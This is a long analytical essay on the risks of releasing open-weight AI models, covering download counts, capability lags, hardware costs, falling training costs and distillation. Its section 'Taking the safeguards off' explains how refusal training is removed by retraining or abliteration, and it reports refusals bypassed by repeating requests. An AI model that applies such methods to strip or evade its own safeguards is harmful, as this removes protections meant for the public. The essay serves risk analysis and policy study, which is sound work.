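Hugging Face counted 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month, according to Z.ai's model card, and other users published 37 compressed versions. Automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly, so the number of people with a copy is far smaller. Suppose only one download in a hundred left a lasting copy, and the world's police forces found 99.9% of those copies. About four would remain, and anyone holding one could post it again. A court could order Hugging Face to delete the page, but it could not easily remove copies from a hard drive in another country or a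 file-sharing network that no company runs.

A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up the controls of a closed service, such as monitoring and bans. In July 2026, AISI wrote that "these options are lost permanently".

Releasing a model's weights makes mistakes harder to correct. A developer that keeps its weights private and discovers that its model is helping poisoners can change the service the same day. A developer that has released the weights can only publish a safer version, and the poisoners will keep the old one. It therefore has to find every dangerous skill before release, but developers don't always anticipate these skills. Z.ai acknowledged in GLM-5.3's model card that the model's "cyber capability developed faster than we expected".

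### Taking the safeguards off

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training only adjusts the weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. They can briefly retrain the model on examples in which it complies. They can also use a method called abliteration, which needs no retraining. Researchers compare the model's internal activity when it refuses and when it answers, find the pattern that goes with refusing, and edit the weights to suppress it. The model then rarely refuses and keeps most of its other skills.

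Attackers may not need these methods. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

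Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attackers who retrain the model and adjusts the weights until the simulated attacks fail. As of 2026, this offers some protection against the attacks the developer thought of, but a longer or different retraining run usually defeats it.

Filtering the training data looks more promising. If the developer leaves out texts on dangerous biology, the model has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. In experiments on fairly small models, filtering reduced general ability only slightly and took much more retraining to undo than refusals do. However, an attacker who has the missing papers can train the model on them or paste them into a question. Filtering therefore works best against novices who wouldn't know which papers to look for. It is also unclear how well filtering works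 for the largest models, which might infer some of the missing material from ordinary biology.

Filtering training data is less useful against hacking. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from later training, in which it practiced tasks and was rewarded for succeeding. Removing hacking manuals from the original training text would probably not have prevented those gains. AISI thinks that combining several methods could meaningfully reduce the risk of open models, but that none guarantees safety.

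### The exploit that leaked from the NSA

A dangerous file can do severe damage after its release even if a defense already exists. The NSA had an exploit called EternalBlue that let it run code on other people's Windows computers over a network. On April 14, 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, reportedly because the NSA had warned the company.

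Many organizations had not installed the patch. On May 12, 59 days after its release, the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding a ransom. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, and the health service canceled thousands of appointments. NotPetya followed on June 27. It combined EternalBlue with stolen passwords, so one unpatched machine could expose patched ones on the same network. The White House put NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. By their account, two hostile states had used an American spy tool within eleven weeks of the leak.

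A leaked model would be harder to defend against than EternalBlue in one respect. EternalBlue relied on flaws that a single update could fix, so any computer with that update was immune to it. No single update protects against a model that can find new flaws. On the other hand, EternalBlue was ready to use, while a model needs hardware, time and somebody to direct it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

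If closed developers keep a dangerous model private, the public gets an equivalent when an open-weight developer catches up. Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the first closed model that scored as well as a given open one:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the matching closed model

In July 2026, AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, giving each model five attempts at each task. The easiest 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 usually require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

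AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates this would take an expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

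CAISI tested the same model on a wider range of skills. It estimates a model's ability from which tasks the model solves and how hard they are. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which raises a 50% chance to about 91%. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months.

Using its own index of general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate Epoch AI index to place GLM-5.3.

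| Measurement | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
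| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

The results vary partly because the tests differ. A model may have every skill a 32-step attack requires and still fail to carry it through, and AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a skill or failed to sustain the attack. Public tests can also overstate a model's ability. Most good models now do well on GPQA Diamond, a public science exam, and developers can train for it. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 91.4% on that exam and Claude Mythos Preview 92.9%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Claude Mythos Preview 80.1%.

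The lag grows by a month every month until the next open release, then drops suddenly, so a measurement taken just after a release gives a smaller number than one taken just before. The measurements cover too few models and use methods too different to establish that the hacking lag shrank until July and then grew again.

None of these figures predicts how quickly open models will match the next big advance. AISI gave this warning about the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Soon afterward, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) suggested a wide gap between K3 and the best closed models. In 41 tasks that involved building exploits from flaws in Chrome's code, K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so in 20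 tasks on average.

GLM-5.3 closed much of that gap within weeks. On the same set of tasks, which also gives credit for partial progress, it scored 54.4% in Z.ai's tests, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The two set-ups differ somewhat, and CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 was slightly lower, at 21.4%.

The figures also don't measure capabilities in biology. AISI says its results don't support inferences about other capabilities, and general indexes are weak evidence of whether a model can guide someone through growing a virus. The lag is small partly because of distillation and partly because several companies choose to publish their best models, so it would grow if they stopped.

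### Who can run a released model

Most people who download a frontier model's weights can't run it at home. The memory it needs is at least

number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, a common format for training. The published version is compressed to 1.56 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about twenty 80-gigabyte chips. Nvidia's newer B300 chips hold 288 gigabytes each, so a single server with eight of them can hold K3 and still have more than 700 gigabytes free for the text the model is processing.

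Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) writes that the hardware for running the most capable models "at full capacity" can cost millions. Companies need that capacity to serve thousands of customers. An attacker needs to run only one copy and can rent the chips by the hour.

A patient attacker could even run K3 without AI chips. The model uses 104 billion weights, or about 58 gigabytes of data, for each token. A large ordinary server can read roughly 500 gigabytes a second from memory, so it could produce at most about eight tokens a second. A 1,000-token answer would take around two minutes. That is fast enough for someone asking how to culture a pathogen, but much too slow for a hacking task that needs tens of millions of tokens.

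GLM-5.3 is easier to run. It has 753 billion weights, so a version compressed to four bits per weight takes about 380 gigabytes and fits on five 80-gigabyte chips. People can also pay a hosting company to run an open model for them, although the host could monitor what they do. At the prices AISI used, one full attempt at a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6.

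Models that run on much cheaper machines later gain similar abilities. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to fit on one top gaming card, which then cost under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, published in July 2025, scored 74% on the GPQA Diamond benchmark, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real delay may be somewhat longer.

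Epoch AI lists no newer estimate among its findings as of late October 2026. If the interval still holds, a model as good as Mythos Preview will fit on a gaming card by about April 2027. That date is extrapolated from benchmark scores, which may be a poor guide to long hacking tasks. Z.ai's smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion weights, would still need five gaming cards at four bits per weight.

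### The least cautious developer decides

A skill becomes public when the first developer that has it decides to publish:

release date = the earliest, across all developers, of (date the developer reaches the skill + time it waits)

Anthropic's caution with Mythos Preview could therefore keep such skills from the public only until two weeks after Z.ai caught up in August, when Z.ai released its own model.

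A release becomes more likely as more developers become able to build a dangerous model. If five developers each have a 90% chance of holding one back, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With ten developers it is 65%. This can happen even if no developer is reckless, because when they honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is, the one with the lowest estimate of the danger publishes it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

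Z.ai took some precautions with GLM-5.3. According to Axios, it announced on August 14 that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and would give selected security partners access first. It described the model as an "open shield" for defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

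The two weeks do not seem to have produced lasting safeguards. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor, report that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's refusals but did not work on safeguarded Claude models. They also cite a September assessment in which CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Two weeks was also too short for most defenders to prepare. Windows users had more than eight weeks to install a finished patch before the WannaCry attack, and many still hadn't installed it.

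*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat because Kimi K3 failed to run its own code in any of the 41 Chrome tasks. That is reasonable evidence about K3, but GLM-5.3 scored far higher on the same tasks. The results from simulated networks are a better reason to be cautious about overestimating the threat. K3 completed one simulation, "The Last Ones", in one of ten attempts, but the evaluators had given it access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

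### Will China keep allowing releases?

Since Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, a decision by the Chinese government could change the lag more than any safeguard. Webster thinks the government could certainly stop these releases, and infers that it did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but also for stronger risk awareness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Some observers took the call for openness as a promise to keep publishing. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

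China has practical reasons to let its companies publish model weights. Open models put Chinese technology into products around the world, help startups attract money and talent, and undercut expensive American services. Chinese companies are also short of chips, which makes it hard for them to serve many customers while training their next models.

Webster thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is a more plausible reason for Beijing to stop the releases than dissidents using them to organize, which people often predict. He doubts that prediction because the government already monitors the platforms where dissidents would have to reach people. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told the *South China Morning Post* that China may reach the same conclusion as the United States once open models approach the cyber and biological risks of Mythos (Shen,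 2026).

GLM-5.3 was an early test of these predictions, and Z.ai was able to publish it. The best open-weight model in early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was also Chinese. It was about three months behind the closed frontier, while the leading American open-weight model was about six months behind. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, the best new open models would come from elsewhere, so a Chinese ban might at first give defenders about three more months. It would not affect models that people had already downloaded. To give defenders much more time, China would need other countries to restrict releases too, including the United States, whose restrictions on models have so far been piecemeal.

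### When an old model stops being dangerous

If open models become outdated within a year, a single release may not matter much for harms where defenders keep improving and attackers have to keep up. For example, a spam filter built with a new model can catch messages written by an old one. Likewise, software that updates itself can receive fixes for flaws that an old model might exploit.

An old model can stay useful to attackers for longer than one might expect. In the Firefox attacks that Ament and colleagues tested, each new batch of fixes gave the same model something new to work on, so this danger will last until Mozilla ships fixes as soon as it publishes them.

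People can also improve a model after its release. GLM-5.2's weights were already public when Z.ai more than doubled the model's score on exploit building through further training alone. Z.ai has skilled staff and a lot of computing power, which most criminals lack, but a hostile government could do similar work on any published model. A developer's tests before release can't measure what other people will later add to the model.

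The argument fails for harms that need only a fixed capability. A published image generator from 2022 can still make fake nude pictures of somebody's colleague, although far better generators exist. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen will stay useful to terrorists until vaccines or other defenses make the pathogen harmless.

For such harms, the first release above the dangerous level matters most. Once a model with the skill is public, withholding another equally capable one denies attackers very little. That first release has probably already happened for hacking at the level of Mythos Preview, but nobody has publicly shown that it has happened for pandemic weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but it did not check whether the answers were correct.

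## How fast others can train an equivalent model

Even if every developer with a dangerous model kept it private, other groups could eventually train their own. The largest training runs now cost around a billion dollars, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls every year. Whether a permanent ban can work depends on how fast that cost falls and how low it eventually gets.

### What it costs to repeat an old result

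The most direct way to measure the fall in training costs is to compare what a model first cost with what someone later spent to match it. Pilz and colleagues give two examples. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth as much.

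In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reports that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, he writes, nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, could train an equally good model for $73.

| Result | First cost | Later cost | Years between | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 93% accuracy | $1,000 | $5 | 4 | 3.8-fold |
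| GPT-3 | $4.6 million | $460,000 | 2 | 3.2-fold |
| GPT-2 | $43,000 | $73 | 7 | 2.5-fold |

These figures partly reflect cheaper hardware. For GPT-2, Byrnes guesses that hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning methods for 5, and code better suited to the chips for 2.5. He has not checked this breakdown in detail, but it implies that the three factors other than hardware together produced about a 100-fold improvement in seven years, or slightly less than twofold a year.

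Few people bother to reproduce an old model exactly, and the models they do reproduce are small by today's standards. So researchers have to compare many different models to learn about recent ones.

### Three times a year, or sixty

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to estimate r, the factor by which the training computation needed to reach a fixed benchmark score falls each year. One is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less and less computation, and draw a line through them. The other is to fit an equation that relates score, computation and release date across a set of models.

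The best-known estimate comes from fitting an equation to language models from 2012 to 2023. The computation needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months, according to MIT CSAIL, whose university took part in the work. That makes r, the factor by which the required computation falls each year, a little under 3.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also arrive at about 3, but they measure the cost of running models. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, which gave the price of taking the whole test. Then they fitted

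log(price of the test) = a + b × log-odds(score) + c × date

where c shows how fast the price falls when the score stays the same. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the best-value models. To isolate better methods, they looked only at open-weight models, which many companies can host, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about threefold a year.

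The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, gives a much higher estimate. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models released between 2023 and 2025 and an index that combines several benchmarks. For each score on the index, it fits a line to estimate how fast the training compute needed to reach that score falls. The median decline is 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's confidence in each line is about 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold decline for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2-fold and 200-fold.

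MIRI uses the term "catch-up progress" for how quickly followers can match what a leader has already done. This is the more relevant quantity for a fixed dangerous capability, provided the measurement is right.

Estimates from 2026 still differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold a year, based on a 2024 study. Epoch AI guesses 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3- to 60-fold. The most recent paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), pools four earlier estimates and gets about 2.5-fold, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. It gives most weight to the cost of running models, because Tadepalli wants to know how much research AI systems could do on a fixed number of chips.

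### Why the estimates are so far apart

The line-drawing method is very sensitive to individual models. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolated over a year, that is a 5^12-fold improvement, or about 240 million-fold. One of MIRI's lines falls 30,000-fold a year. Such outliers affect the median less than the average, which is a good reason to take the median of 16 more seriously than the average of 60.

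Three other problems push the high estimates up. Developers tune newer models to score highly on well-known benchmarks. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, so they use less computation in training but more for each question. And many small models learn from the outputs of bigger ones, but nobody counts the computation used to train the bigger models.

All three may affect a comparison between two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth as much training computation. At that rate, the computation needed to match a given model would fall about 40-fold a year. But the newer model got its scores by reasoning at length, and Alibaba had trained it partly on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models.

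Some of these objections might not matter to an attacker. If a model can guide an attack, it makes little difference that it thinks for ten minutes first. The savings from learning from a bigger model are also real if the attacker can access one. A ban that kept dangerous models private would make that harder, so the high estimates partly depend on the ban having already failed.

The low estimates have different weaknesses. The threefold figure for training uses data that end in 2023 and leaves out everything developers do after the initial training on text, the source of much of the recent improvement in reasoning. The threefold figure for prices doesn't measure training. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, the flagship OpenAI had released eleven weeks earlier, and beats it on 9 of 23 benchmarks. That price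 difference doesn't show that training a flagship model became five times cheaper in eleven weeks. Byrnes thinks running costs have fallen mainly because small models learn from ever-better large ones.

The choice of models affects the estimate just as much. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the computation needed for a modest score on a general-knowledge benchmark fell 50-fold. With small developers included, the computation needed for the same score fell almost 8,000-fold. If each drop took the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data, the yearly rates were about 6-fold for major developers and about 60-fold with small developers included.

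There may be no single rate at which training an equivalent model gets cheaper, because some skills get cheaper much faster than others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that a given amount of initial training can achieve. On four of six benchmarks, the limits fitted to older models still described newer ones well. The limit rose steadily only in mathematics. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge suggests that this is because developers improve the skills they collect data for. He expects that the old Llama 2 would still beat the much newer Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008. If he is right, skill at growing viruses won't get cheaper at the same rate as skill at mathematics unless somebody collects the data.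 Somebody probably will, because drug companies would pay for a model with similar skills.

The evidence suggests that, for language models in general, the resources needed to train an equivalent model fall several-fold a year. A 60-fold annual fall is unlikely to last more than a year or two, and a fall of less than twofold a year is hard to reconcile with the GPT-3 example and most of the statistical estimates.

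### From a billion dollars to a million

Suppose that a model with a dangerous skill costs $1 billion to train today. If the cost falls by a factor of r every year, the time until it costs $1 million is

years = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(r)

and the same formula works for other targets, with 1,000 replaced by the total reduction. The slowest rate in the table comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They estimate that better methods made small training runs less than 100 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, which is at most about 1.5-fold a year.

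| Fall per year | Basis | Years to $10 million | Years to $1 million | Years to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, small runs | 11.4 | 17.0 | 28.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli | 5.0 | 7.5 | 12.6 |
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 4.2 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

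At the low end of MIRI's forecast, a twofold yearly improvement, the cost would take 10 years to fall to $1 million. At the high end, 200-fold, it would take 1.3 years. Cheaper chips would shorten all these times. Byrnes cites an Epoch AI figure that a dollar buys about 30% more computation each year, which would cut the time for a threefold yearly improvement from 6.3 years to about 5.1.

Extrapolating this far is risky. If training efficiency improved 60-fold a year for three years, someone could match today's largest training run with about 2×10^21 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of what GPT-3 took. That seems very unlikely. Epoch AI notes that its guess of 10-fold a year implies a millionfold improvement over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, though the two designs don't look that different. A rate from two good years may reflect a few large gains that nobody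 can repeat, such as the first use of reasoning training.

Progress could also speed up. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, and Tadepalli simulated whether this could make progress keep accelerating without more chips or more human researchers. It did in 49% of his simulations, though he warns that this figure is not a probability. If it did happen, the times in the table could be far too long.

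The table also covers only the final training run. Anyone repeating it would have to pay for data, staff and usually several failed attempts, so a project with a $1 million final run might cost $5 million in total.

### Who gets a capability, and when

Better training methods let more developers reach existing capabilities (the access effect) and let each developer achieve more with the same budget (the performance effect). To show how the two effects interact over time, Pilz and colleagues imagine large investors that develop the most advanced models, companies with smaller budgets, and university groups or individuals with very little money.

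Suppose that training a model with Capability X costs $1 billion in 2026, that the cost falls tenfold each year, and that budgets stay the same. At first, only the large investors can afford to train one. A company with $10 million can do so in 2028, and a university group with $100,000 in 2030. By then the large investors can train a model that would have cost $10 trillion with 2026 methods, so they will probably have found several newer capabilities, some of them dangerous. Each of these then spreads in the same way.

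The large investors' lead helps less if a skill has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and had little room left to improve. Once the leaders reach the ceiling, the access effect continues and followers catch up completely. Some weapons skills may also have a ceiling, in which case a terrorist would lose little by using an older model.

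The model assumes that new methods reach everyone at once, but Mertens and colleagues found that developers differ in efficiency. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to the amount of computation used, but among smaller models some developers are up to 61 times as efficient as others. A group without the best methods might therefore need 60 times the computation. That would delay it by about 3.7 years if costs fall threefold a year, or 1.8 years if they fall tenfold. Keeping methods secret can delay others by that much, unless the methods leak first.

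It also assumes that groups use only models they trained themselves. But they can download other people's models and improve them, which is much cheaper than training one from scratch.

### Where the decline could stop

The cost of training a model to have a given skill can't fall forever, since any training takes some computation. For a ban meant to last decades, where the cost settles matters more than how fast it falls. Governments might be able to keep watching every group that can afford the training if the cost stays high, but if it ends up low, a slower decline only delays the point at which there are too many groups to watch.

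People who expect a low floor often start with the human brain. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that around 10^15 FLOP per second would probably be enough to match what a brain does, with a plausible range from 10^13 to 10^17. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so

computation in a brain by age 30 ≈ 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

In that time a person can become an expert virologist. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier for Grok 4, a dollar buys about 4×10^17 FLOP, so 10^24 FLOP costs $2.5 million. Across Carlsmith's range, the cost runs from $25,000 to $250 million.

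This shows at most that such efficient learning is possible. Evolution shaped the brain before the person was born, and nobody knows how to write a program that learns as well. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* describes how the researcher Ajeya Cotra allowed for this by multiplying the figure by about 1,000. The result is $2.5 billion, more than today's largest training runs cost. *Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI* notes that the existence of a fairly simple learning algorithm is almost no evidence of how hard it is to find. AI researchers might find it next year, or it might take decades.

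The true minimum could also be well below the estimate based on the brain. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough but not the fewest that would work. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software could multiply effective computing power by about 10^12. If half of those twelve factors of ten applied to the cost of training, a $1 billion run would eventually cost $1,000.

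A dangerous model may not need a person's full range of abilities. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, or $250 at today's prices. AlphaFold can't guide anyone through an attack, but they think models that predict how a pathogen interacts with its host could help with bioweapons at a similarly low cost. Training specialized tools like these may already take so little compute that no control on computing would matter.

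### Data, experiments and scale

Those who expect a higher floor say that computation is only part of the cost. Companies now pay large sums for expert-written examples and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025, according to Millidge, who thinks most of it came from the big AI laboratories. Practicing is easy when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming. But finding out whether a virus grew takes days in a laboratory, so a developer can't run that exercise a million times.

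Finding better methods takes computing power too, because many ideas help in a small test and fail in a large one, or the other way around. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25. Someone with only enough computing power for the small test would not know about the thousandfold gain.

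Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues think most past progress came from changes that help more at larger scales. They removed or replaced individual components of language models and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, well short of the 21.7-fold gain they expected from multiplying the separate results. By their extrapolation, 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from two changes that help more at larger scales, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. If this continues, the minimum needed to train an equivalent model will stay high for groups with small budgets.

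However, their experiments used tiny models and left out most improvements in data. The pattern may also result from how companies choose to do research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If they faced a long-term shortage of computing power, they might develop methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A lasting limit on chips could therefore lead to methods that let others train an equivalent model despite the limit.

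The arguments for a high floor are strongest for the first developer to train such a model. That developer's datasets, practice exercises and experimental results can all leak, and a follower who has them doesn't need to pay to produce them. A ban that relied on a high floor would therefore require guarding the training data and methods as well as the weights.

Even if the computation needed to train a skill could never fall below some minimum, the price could keep falling. Suppose that a skill always takes 4×10^24 FLOP, which costs $10 million today. If a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, the price drops to about $53,000 in twenty years and below $10,000 in twenty-seven. Chips will reach physical limits at some point, perhaps before then, but a skill that is expensive to train in 2026 may not still be expensive in 2056.

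### Could outsiders work out the methods?

In 1964 the US government's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to test whether a country with no nuclear experience could design a bomb from public sources. It hired three physicists, one of them as a replacement, who had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. They read the open literature and did their own calculations. When they wanted to test a component, they described the experiment on paper, and the laboratory's specialists told them what the result would have been.

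The physicists chose to design an implosion bomb, which uses conventional explosives to squeeze plutonium and is harder to get right than the simplest uranium bomb. The experiment ended in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. The declassified summary is heavily censored, but the laboratory's experts apparently considered the design credible. The Manhattan Project had employed many of the world's best physicists on the same problem, but the newcomers already knew that a bomb was possible and had two decades of published physics to draw on.

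The experiment did not test whether the team could get plutonium, shape it, build the explosives around it or set the bomb off, and for most countries getting the plutonium is the hardest part. It also involved only one team, whose members were well trained, drew a salary and could put questions to the best weapons laboratory in the country, so it provides little evidence about what amateurs working in secret could do.

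For AI, the experiment suggests that keeping methods secret will not stop capable people for long if they know what they are looking for. The Chinese company DeepSeek provided some direct evidence of this when it came close to matching OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months and with less training computation, even though OpenAI had kept the model's details secret. But DeepSeek had skilled engineers and many chips, and Epoch AI thinks it may also have had help from the outputs of other models.

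Chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium, but better methods keep reducing the number needed to train a model. A group that completes its training run also has a working model, whereas a physicist with a finished bomb design still has to build the bomb.

### A floor of $10 million and a floor of $10,000

Suppose the cost of training a model to have a particular skill levels off at $10 million. At $2.25 per chip-hour, that pays for 1,000 chips for about six months. Any government, thousands of companies, many universities and a rich criminal organization could afford it. Aum Shinrikyo, which built its own sarin factory, could have too. Most lone attackers could not, and they would also struggle to rent 1,000 chips for half a year without raising suspicion.

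At $10,000, the same calculation gives eight chips for a little over three weeks. That is a single server, which a graduate student or small business might rent for ordinary work. *The Closing Window* predicts that controls based on computing power will eventually become infeasible if progress continues, for example once a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

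Bostrom's assumption that one person in a million would destroy civilization gives a rough sense of the difference between a $10 million model and a $10,000 one. About two million people own $10 million or more, so about two of his 8,000 attackers could pay for the expensive model themselves. Well over two billion adults own $10,000 or more, so at least 2,000 attackers could pay for the cheap one. If risk grows with the logarithm of the number of attackers, a minimum cost of $10 million removes about 92% of it and a minimum of $10,000 about 15%. These estimates overstate the benefit of the higher minimum because they ignore groups that pool their money. They also leave out the skill needed to train a model, which understates the benefit of both minimums, although AI systems can increasingly supply that skill.

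If training an equivalent model costs at least $10 million, guarding the weights is still worthwhile, because a thief who posts them gives thousands of people a model they could never have paid to train. Guarding them achieves very little if the minimum is only $10,000. That would rent the twenty chips used to run Kimi K3 for only one or two weeks, so anyone who could afford to run a stolen model of that size for a month could afford to train their own.

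## Copying a model's abilities without its weights

A group that can't afford to train a dangerous model from scratch can cut the cost through distillation, which requires only an account with the service that sells a stronger model. If distillation makes training ten times cheaper, the group can afford its own model about two years sooner when training costs fall threefold a year, or one year sooner when they fall tenfold. That is a serious loss for anyone trying to delay the spread of dangerous models. It is a bigger problem for a permanent ban, because the only sure way to prevent distillation is to stop selling the stronger model.

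### How one model learns from another

In the original method, a developer runs the same text through two models and compares their predictions. The larger model, called the teacher, gives a probability for every possible next token. Training then adjusts the smaller one, the student, to reduce

loss = −Σ (teacher's probability) × log(student's probability)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 6%, so the student also learns which wrong answers are nearly right.

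Customers of a closed service usually see only the model's output text. They can still save each question with its answer and train a student model to predict the answer, as with any other text. Sokhansanj (2026) adds in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that a developer can also train the student on the teacher model's step-by-step reasoning, where the service reveals it, and use the teacher to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

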